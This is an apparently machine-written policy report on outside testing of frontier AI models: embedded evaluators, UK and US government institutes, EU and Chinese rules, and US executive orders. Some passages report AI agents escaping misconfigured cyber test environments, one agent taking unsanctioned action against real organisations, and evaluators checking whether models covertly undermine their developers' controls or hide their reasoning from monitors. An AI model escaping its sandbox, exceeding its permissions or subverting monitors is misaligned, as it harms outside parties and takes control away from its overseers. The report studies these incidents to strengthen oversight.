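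Accenture and Anthropic have ties beyond the fee. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that they have run a joint business group since December 2025, and that a group of evaluators published an open letter opposing other significant commercial ties of this kind. Accenture is large enough to manage without Anthropic's fees, but it helps clients adopt AI in partnership with the company it is evaluating, so it has its own interest in a reassuring report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement and says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess, but a ban on equity does not cover a shared line of business.

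Charitable money avoids these conflicts, and much of the field has relied on it. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls such support unpredictable and too small, and proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. This would weaken the link between a company's payment and an evaluator's verdict. The Forum belongs to the developers, however, so someone else would have to choose the evaluators to prevent the companies from jointly choosing their own.

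### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on choosing and paying auditors comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired private auditors to measure their emissions. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system in a two-year randomised experiment with 473 plants.

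About half of the plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies then repeated the measurements at randomly selected plants to check the auditors' figures. In the second year, the researchers added a bonus for accurate reporting.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For particulates (fine airborne matter), they reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, while the researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also cut their pollution modestly, by about 0.21 standard deviations on a combined measure. The researchers achieved this by changing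 how auditors worked, without changing the pollution limits.

The experiment shows that a whole profession can produce false reports when its clients choose it, pay it and face no checks. AI developers also choose their evaluators, and some pay them. Random re-checking would be fairly easy to copy. A second team could repeat a sample of the first team's tests on the same version of the model, if the developer kept that version and gave access to it again.

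Random assignment would be harder for AI evaluations than it was for pollution audits in Gujarat. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors who could do roughly the same job, while there are only a few frontier developers, and a biosecurity group cannot take over a cyber assessment. A pollution auditor also compares a reading with a legal limit, whereas an AI evaluator often has to judge whether a set of tests was good enough, and two competent teams could honestly disagree. Gujarat's regulator could punish plants once it had accurate figures, but a truthful report on an AI model may change little if nobody has the power to act on it.

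Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, METR and several other AI evaluators publish much of their work under their own names, so critics can examine it and a careless report can damage their reputation. Nobody has shown that AI evaluators falsify results on anything like the scale found in Gujarat. The experiment is a reason to change the incentives before a larger paid industry develops, but it is weaker evidence about how current evaluators behave.

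### Assurance levels and minimum conditions

A reader who sees that a model "passed an external assessment" cannot tell whether the assessor spent two days sending queries or four months inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage and co-authors, defines frontier AI auditing as outsiders using secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and assess its systems and practices against relevant standards. The paper recommends that auditors examine the whole organisation, because a model's safety also depends on who can access it and how staff respond to warnings.

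The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1 to AAL-4. An AAL-1 audit examines particular systems for a limited time, while AAL-4 means continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive its auditors. At higher levels, auditors get deeper access and take less on trust. The level describes how much confidence a reader can place in the auditor's conclusion, not how safe the model is. Even a high-level audit could conclude that the company's claims are false.

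According to a summary by RockCyber, a security firm, the authors treat AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible. The levels would make it harder for a company to present a short, narrow test as a thorough audit. They could also give false precision, since two auditors might both claim AAL-2 after very different work unless somebody checked the auditors. Lawmakers have begun to consider licensing auditors to address this.

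Evaluators have drawn up more immediate conditions of their own. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing groups, has a standard called AEF-1, which SecureBio helped to write and has adopted. One requirement is that evaluators have sufficient access and resources. SecureBio says it meets this by testing a pre-release version as close as possible to the one customers will use, with the same tools, reasoning settings and safeguards. A small evaluator can cite the standard when negotiating with a developer. The standard would have more force if all evaluators refused work that fell short of it, because at present a developer can look for one that asks for less.

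### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. Negotiations over the right to publish soon became difficult. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV, says that both companies had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A source told Reuters that Anthropic later became more open.

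Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Boero stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that the company cannot veto the evaluators' conclusions. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can question those in public without revealing what the company removed.

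Other evaluators at Anthropic have weaker rights. Those with the narrowest access, currently including SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish. Anthropic also plans an intermediate arrangement in which evaluators would get more information and be free to publish, subject to redactions they can challenge. It says it will consider giving SecureBio more access after the current review. Until then, the absence of a critical SecureBio report on this review does not mean that SecureBio found no problems.

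OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four outside groups. The table compares the work at both companies.

| Evaluator | Developer | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to model architecture, customer data or privileged material |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
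| Accenture | Anthropic | Model behaviour, alignment and safeguards | Anthropic pays, and the two companies have other business together |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly undermine their developer's controls | Agreed claims, models and periods only |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a further test of its monitors is planned | One selected training run in the first phase |
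| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. At OpenAI, a team of six has four months to examine four such claims, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI claims that training did not reward models for subverting its controls, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. The claims depend on one another. If a model could hide its reasoning, the absence of detected attempts during internal use would be much less reassuring, because the monitors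 might have missed some.

Apollo can publish its conclusions, and OpenAI may not demand that a finding be removed simply because it is unfavourable. But OpenAI can withhold confidential evidence from the public, so readers might have to take a conclusion on trust. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, citing TechCrunch, adds that OpenAI selects the employees who may talk to Apollo, although Apollo can suggest names. Apollo also cannot publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

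In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. He also thought Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He is right about the access, since an employee can ask a colleague about a rumour, while Apollo has to go through a list of approved people. There is a reasonable case for confirming staff remarks before publication, because an engineer may be mistaken about another team's work, but a weaker one for letting the company choose whom the evaluators hear from.

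Staff also need to feel safe talking to evaluators. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, staff who are afraid could withhold useful information from the evaluators it has since invited in. The day before Anthropic announced its agreement, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, which would help.

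### People, secrets, delay and damage

One objection to wider outside testing is that too few people can do it. METR now has teams or projects at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the obvious recruits for any expansion already work for developers. OpenAI's protocols include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which reduce the risk that evaluators will be lenient with a future employer but also leave fewer people eligible. Apollo's approach partly answers the objection, because a small team can check four important claims even though it could never inspect a whole company. AI agents can also do some of the reading, though METR's experience in August suggests that people will have to check the agents' work closely.

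Companies also worry that an outsider given the weights, or a method for making a pathogen, could leak them. Casper and colleagues reply that companies can give evaluators deep access without letting them take anything away, by using controlled software, secure rooms and contracts with legal penalties. METR's use of Anthropic's offices and hardware follows this model. Working on the company's machines protects its secrets, but it may also let the company see which records the evaluators open, so contracts should limit how the company uses that information.

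Companies can fairly object that a long test delays release if it starts after the model is ready, particularly if a competitor does not wait. This objection applies less to embedded evaluators, who can begin during training. They may still find something that justifies a delay, but a company that invited them in has little reason to object to that.

Outside testing can also cause harm. Claude models got out of misconfigured cyber test environments and into the systems of real organisations, and Tom's Guide reports that METR is now investigating the episode. In August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations. This was a sensible precaution, but it also meant that the developer itself had stopped outside scrutiny of a dangerous capability.

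An evaluator that runs a capable model with weakened safeguards takes on some of the developer's duties. It should confirm that the test environment is sealed, watch the run, be able to stop it and warn anyone affected. Its contract with the developer needs to cover these duties as well as secrecy and publication. The contract also needs to specify who compensates a third party when the evaluator set up the environment badly, and who does so when the developer gave it wrong information about the model. Small nonprofits could not pay for a serious breach, so putting all the liability on evaluators would drive them out, but evaluators with no liability would have less reason to check their work. Compulsory insurance, with the developer contributing to the premium, would be one way to divide the risk.

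### Researchers without an invitation

Many people who find flaws in AI models are academics, journalists or independent security researchers who use the public version and have no contract with the developer. Developers' terms of service commonly forbid attempts to get round safeguards, so a researcher who tests whether a model will help with a crime may lose their account or face a legal threat. Because of this risk, some will test less or keep quiet about what they find.

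In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow agreed rules for disclosing flaws. Developers would also protect those researchers from losing their accounts, which the paper treats as a separate problem because a company can shut out a critic without suing. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* records support for such safe harbours at a workshop on outside testing. In the keynote, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence criticised a system in which companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

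The main worry is that criminals would claim to be researchers. A safe harbour can deal with this by protecting only people who report flaws promptly, avoid harming real victims and do not publish dangerous instructions. Software companies have run similar programmes for years. It is harder to decide who should judge good faith. If the developer does, a researcher with an embarrassing finding has little protection, so an independent body would have to hear disputes over suspended accounts. Even then, uninvited researchers would have only black-box access, and only once the model was on sale. They can find flaws that the company and its chosen evaluators missed, but customers will usually be using the model by then.

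## Civilian government testing bodies

Government institutes can test models using knowledge that private evaluators usually lack, especially classified information about weapons and hostile hackers. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave this as a reason for founding the British body, arguing that only governments could run evaluations on national security. It also promised publicly accountable evaluations, because developers' own research followed no common standard. In Britain and the United States, however, both government institutes and private evaluators need the developer's agreement to test an unreleased model.

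### From agreement to feedback

A test begins with a standing agreement between the institute and the developer. In May 2026, CAISI, the American centre, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said it had renegotiated its earlier ones. The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release, including in classified facilities, and do research with the developers. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

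The developer then gives the institute access to a version of the model. CAISI says developers often supply one with reduced or no safeguards. UK AISI's cyber testers disable some safety filters and let the model use the open internet, according to the institute's *Incident Report* (2026).

In July 2026, during a routine test, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. Staff had run one cyber challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI had made much the same mistake as the developers it checks. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and published an account a week later.

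Many of the British testers used to work for those developers. In the United States, evaluators from other agencies can join a test, and a group of government specialists called the TRAINS Taskforce gives regular feedback.

After a test, the institute tells the developer what it found, and the developer decides what to fix. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This suggests that UK AISI does more useful work for developers, but doesn't prove it, because developers choose what goes into a card and may have to leave out findings that the US government considers sensitive.

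Neither institute can stop a release. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, a Polish news report, covers how OpenAI and Anthropic told British MPs they would respond if UK AISI or the intelligence services warned them about a model. OpenAI's representative said the company could halt training or deployment, and Anthropic's said it would withdraw a model if the evidence was convincing. The companies would decide what counts as convincing. Both also said that they do not always control models that run on other firms' systems.

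The US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, but not through its testing body. Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a researcher at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards that might help attackers. Amazon's chief executive told officials, and the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic then cut off all users, including Americans, while noting that the same technique worked on models that had been on sale for months. Two weeks later the department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again.

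CAISI appears to have tested the model days before it went offline, and its director reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. According to Transformer, the tests seem to have had little influence on the outcome, which depended on a contest between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The Commerce Department thus had a legal tool that could take a model off the market and a team able to assess the model, but no rule linking the team's assessments to the use of that tool.

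### UK AISI and CAISSI compared

The two institutes have similar formal powers and very different resources.

| | UK AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Evaluates frontier models, researches safeguards and advises the government | Runs national security evaluations, makes voluntary agreements with developers and supports voluntary standards |
| Annual budget | About £66 million | $10 million, plus about $5 million a year from a two-year loan |
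| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's total |
| Head | Henry de Zoete | An acting director, who also heads NIST |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

The British figures for money and technical staff come from Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column. The Associated Press reports that CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer also counts the loan from a federal fund for modernising technology, and calculates that UK AISI has almost six times as much as CAISI. By either count, the United States, where most frontier models are built, spends far less on testing them than Britain, which builds almost none.

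Money matters here mainly because of salaries. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's top science adviser, told a House committee in July that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted to recruit them for limited "tours of duty". UK AISI also persuades people to take pay cuts, but its larger team is less disrupted when some of them return to the companies.

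UK AISI also has closer ties to the rest of its government. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser. It has been less attentive to Parliament. In September 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee on business and trade, complained to de Zoete that the institute had not confirmed a requested meeting for almost two months. He added that it had then offered a date when members would be away (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The access dispute that followed was much more serious, but MPs can hardly hold the institute to account if they cannot meet its director.

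### CAISSI and the White House

CAISI has lacked stable leadership for most of 2026. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became its director in April, but the White House removed him four days later. The publication Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months.

In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that some officials took this as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing. The White House had also made the centre take down its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI was urging the administration to preserve the centre's role.

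Staff were later asked to report informally to the White House, which critics fear could lead to softened findings. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, has a broader worry. He told the Associated Press that he thinks the administration is presenting model safety as a national security matter that requires secrecy and executive discretion, and giving less weight to consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

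The events of June give some support to the opposite view, that closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and money. The centre had the technical knowledge that officials needed when they restricted Mythos, but the president listened to other people.

Britain also shows that a testing body can be close to the head of government without being silenced. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs about a letter from UK AISI that he had asked it to publish. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the letter's warning that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". But the letter supported what Burnham wanted to say about AI, so it does not show how he would treat an unwelcome finding. The White House has already removed a director and halted publication. Unless CAISSI's staff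 and findings are protected, greater closeness is more likely to increase political control over the centre than to increase its influence.

### The dispute over British access

Until September 2026, UK AISI had good access to American models. On 16 June, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a few organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it in early September.

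On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners without giving it to UK AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relayed a Financial Times report that British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. De Zoete wrote in a letter to Byrne that Anthropic had made clear at the time that no organisation outside the United States had the model. He added that the institute was in daily contact with companies including Anthropic and had tested Astra.

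Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes another part of the letter, in which de Zoete said the institute could test models that "represent industry-wide capability jumps". This is narrower than claiming it could test every important model, and it leaves open who decides which models represent a jump.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold their new models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. The request came from Cairncross's office. A senior American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model", according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic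 could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*.

A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, while the government publicly played down the effect. Enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of Politico's story, says the companies must choose between shutting out a well-resourced tester and annoying the White House. It also quotes Anthropic's launch announcement for Mythos 5.1, in which the company said it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners. American pressure is therefore a plausible reason for the earlier refusal too, but Anthropic has not confirmed this.

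The official's claim about a standing policy is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's early access to Mythos, Fable and Astra. The claim could still be true if American agencies had finished testing each model first. More likely, officials applied the policy loosely until the autumn, or extended it to Britain only then.

The request had a reasonable purpose, which was to give the people who defend American networks a short head start. A model that can discover unknown software flaws may endanger those networks, and each additional organisation that holds an unguarded version is another place from which it could leak. But the companies launched the September models anyway, so the institute lost its chance to examine them before customers got them. The US government also gave up a second opinion from a team that, according to Transformer, regularly finds vulnerabilities other agencies miss.

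On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had restored access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, credits lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. The next day, in a speech at Imperial College London, Narayan confirmed that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes him as saying that the government had worked for weeks with Washington and the developers to "retain" access. Ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely, and by saying "retain" Narayan could announce a success without admitting the loss.

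When reporters asked whether the access would last, Narayan said that anyone who relies on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express.

### What consent is worth

A third party was able to suspend UK AISI's agreement with the developers. British officials could not appeal and had no legal claim against the companies. They regained access to the models through talks at the United Nations and at a gathering the King hosted in Scotland. Relying on such talks gives Britain a reason to avoid quarrels with Washington, including over AI regulation, on which the two governments already disagree.

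Access was also unreliable before President Trump returned to office. A report by an earlier Commons committee, described in Rowe's *MPs on AI*, found that the new institute could not get some developers' models to test before release. The companies had agreed to such testing at the British summit in November 2023. The committee wanted the next government to name those that refused.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took up the problem in November 2026. It points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, or any action when the public assessment of a model differs from the company's. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to make AISI a regulator with power to enforce safety standards. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* would make AISI independent but opposes making it a regulator, because developers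 and others might then stop trusting it as a technical body.

That worry has some basis, because engineers may talk more openly to a tester who cannot fine their employer. Britain could avoid the problem by giving a separate regulator the power to demand models and leaving the tests to AISI. But no British law could bind the White House. If Britain required an American company to hand over a model before selling it there, and the company's own government told it not to hand the model over, the company could comply with both by staying out of the British market. Parliament can make refusal more expensive, but Britain's share of the companies' sales limits how expensive it can be.

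### The EU AI Office

The European Union has a much larger market and has already written such powers into law. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission, through its AI Office, demand a developer's technical documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline. A company that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can be fined.

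Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate a model itself if the information it has obtained is not enough to judge whether the developer complies with the Act. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models, especially after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can demand access through an API (the interface through which other software uses a model) or other technical means, including source code, and may appoint outside experts to do the testing.

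These powers became enforceable on 2 August 2026. A developer that refuses access can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If an evaluation reveals a serious systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. UK AISI and CAISI cannot impose fines or any of these measures.

The Act does not create a routine test before release, though. A developer needs no certificate from the AI Office before selling a general-purpose model, and Article 92 requires a specific reason for each evaluation. The Office may also begin with a "structured dialogue", in which the developer explains its own tests and safeguards. A cooperative company may therefore satisfy the Office without giving it access to the model.

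Outsiders cannot easily judge how much the Office has used its powers. Neither article obliges it to announce a request or an evaluation, so a lack of published cases would not show that it has been inactive. Much of the benefit may come without a formal demand, because a company has less reason to refuse an informal question if it knows the Office can compel an answer. But the legal right to inspect a model is of little use without experts to do it, and the Office has to compete with everyone else for the few there are.

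### China's assessments and the international network

China also requires an assessment before release, but mostly for a different purpose. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require a company to complete a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The company can do the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it, and then files the results with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The regulator's officials may also test the model with their own questions.

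A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee describes what the assessment involves. It lists 31 risks, from undermining state power to discrimination, false information and breaches of privacy. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions and draws a sample of at least 1,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. A second set contains questions the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. A third set tests for excessive caution, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those questions.

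China therefore has a compulsory test and a pass mark, both of which Britain and the United States lack. However, the test mainly covers what a model says, so a model could pass it and still be able to break into computer networks. The rules also exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the Chinese public, so they would not cover dangers that arise from internal use.

Nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024 to pool their expertise. China was not among them. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint test, which examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for academic knowledge, multilingual ability and the tendency to invent facts about a supplied text. Later exercises covered AI agents and safeguards in different languages. The network changed its name in December 2025 and now describes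 its work as measurement, evaluation and science.

Llama was a convenient choice because Meta had published its weights, so every institute could run the model without requesting access. The exercises help institutes learn why two teams get different results from the same model, but they do not give smaller members early access to closed models. Burnham has since offered UK AISI's expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street. That would help governments with few specialists. UK AISI's ability to share findings about unreleased American models depends on the developers and, after September, on the US government.

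### When a public body should run the test

In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi, Kriecherbauer, Oueslati and Trager compared nine auditing regimes, including some in other high-risk industries, to decide who should check advanced AI.

They first ask how much a failure could harm people outside the company, since the public has a stronger claim to direct oversight when the harm could be severe. They then consider how sensitive the information is, because a state may not want private firms to handle details of a weapon. Finally, they consider how hard it is to verify the developer's claims. If checking is expensive and outsiders cannot easily tell a good audit from a bad one, a private auditor can do a poor job unnoticed.

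Advanced AI does badly on all three, so the paper recommends that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors, under public supervision, could handle black-box tests and reviews of a company's governance and security. The paper warns that a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of public staff.

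METR, a private nonprofit, has roughly the same access at Anthropic as the company's own risk teams, while government institutes mostly test versions that developers choose to send them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked the Associated Press what role government testing has if companies are also building internal systems and hiring outside evaluators. The best answer is that a private firm can test whether a model writes working attack code but may not know which attacks would defeat a particular country's defences.

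The British dispute shows a problem with the same step. If sensitive information is a reason for a government to test a model, it is also a reason for that government to withhold the model from other governments. The argument therefore supports testing by the United States, where most of the developers are, much more strongly than testing by Britain, which may be better at the tests but has no authority over the companies.

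CAISSI's year points to risks in the first and third steps. Public testers have no commercial reason to approve a model, but their political superiors may have reasons to hide a bad result, and outsiders will find a softened government report as hard to detect as a softened private one. The centre, with about $15 million a year, is also much smaller than the paper proposed. China's system shows that putting the state in charge of testing does not determine what it will test for.

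The three steps are still a useful guide to which tests need public involvement, but they are a weaker reason to give a public body sole charge. In the EU, the AI Office can compel access and then appoint independent experts. This is a sensible compromise in principle, because the government keeps the legal power without having to employ every specialist. METR could do more with that kind of legal backing than it can under an agreement that a developer may decline to renew.

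### Bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which already handles nuclear secrets and runs some of the world's largest supercomputers. Developers of advanced models would have to take part and hand over information on request. Those that released a model without doing so would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no score that a model must reach. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee.

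The AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, is more modest and has made more progress. It would write CAISI into law and give it $20 million a year. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment to raise the amount. FedScoop reports that he said the exact need was still unclear, while Transformer's sources cite a House rule that limited the amount to $20 million.

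The bill would leave testing voluntary, so a developer could still refuse to hand over a model. The bill would make the centre harder for a president to abolish, and that stability might help with recruitment. It also orders a study of whether the centre should leave NIST and gain more powers. Some members of the science committee have discussed moving the centre to the Department of Energy, partly because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting business could conflict with safety.

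Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have also drafted the Great American AI Act, which would authorise $100 million for the centre and have it license private organisations to audit developers. Companies would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. When Transformer described the draft in the summer, Obernolte and Trahan had not introduced it and were trying to pass parts of it separately. The draft had lost most of its Democratic support because of a clause that would override state AI laws.

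The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses. Supporters would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

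## Testing by intelligence and defence agencies

An evaluator has to know how to build a nuclear weapon to judge whether a model could help someone build one, and governments keep much of that knowledge secret. Judging whether a model could help with cyberattacks may also require secret knowledge, such as which unpublished flaws hostile hackers are using or where the government's own networks are weak. Much of the biology behind dangerous pathogens has been published, but a government's estimate of what a hostile group could produce may be secret.

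The tests can be as sensitive as the knowledge they draw on. For example, a list of questions about nuclear weapons would show a reader which facts matter most. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) sharply criticises how the United States now runs its cyber tests, but accepts that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect.

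### The division of labour in 2024

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which President Biden issued on 24 October, divided voluntary tests of developers' models among federal agencies by subject and by whether the tests were classified. The Commerce Department, through the institute now called CAISI, was to be the developers' main contact and to lead unclassified tests before release for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for models' ability to act on their own. The Energy Department, which maintains the country's nuclear warheads, was to lead on nuclear risk. Other agencies were to build teams for classified tests in the fields they knew best.

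From April 2024, Anthropic let specialists from the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Energy Department responsible for the country's nuclear warheads, test a Claude model in a top-secret setting. In August 2025 the company announced that it and the agency had built a classifier, an automated filter that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, and reported that it was 96% accurate in preliminary tests. The agency gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, without having to share weapon designs, and the company generated test conversations from the list. Results on generated conversations may not carry over to real users, but the project shows that an agency can turn secret knowledge into a safeguard that a company can run without holding the secrets.

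### What Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump gave the security agencies a larger role on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding software flaws. Section 3 of his Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, covers model testing.

That section gave three departments 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models: the Treasury, the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) and the Department of Homeland Security. The Defense Department was to act through the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's secret networks. Homeland Security was to act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency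 (CISA), which helps civilian agencies and companies defend themselves. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only had to be consulted.

The process is meant to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA makes the final decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others.

Developers who volunteer can ask the government whether a model still under development would be covered. They can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", under agreed rules on confidentiality, security and use. They can work with officials to choose those partners, which are organisations that receive the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

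The order's 30-day period ends when the trusted partners receive the model, although people often describe the period as a wait before public release. The public may have to wait longer, because the order does not limit how long the partners can have the model to themselves.

Section 3 also bars agencies from reading it as authority for any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a legal publication, argues that even without this bar the president could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without a statute, and that the courts would have stopped him.

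The order attaches few consequences to the label. It does not require the developer of a covered model to add safeguards, fix problems the testers find or delay the launch if the findings are bad. The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, points out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the order does not define a covered frontier model and provides no new money for the tests. It also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about models would be an attractive target for foreign hackers.

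### From 90 days to 30

Trump nearly signed a stricter order. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the spring on a plan that an early draft would have made mandatory. A later draft asked for 90 days' access. Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* reports that Trump was due to sign on 21 May but put it off, saying he did not want to risk reducing America's lead over China. The version he signed twelve days later had the 30-day limit.

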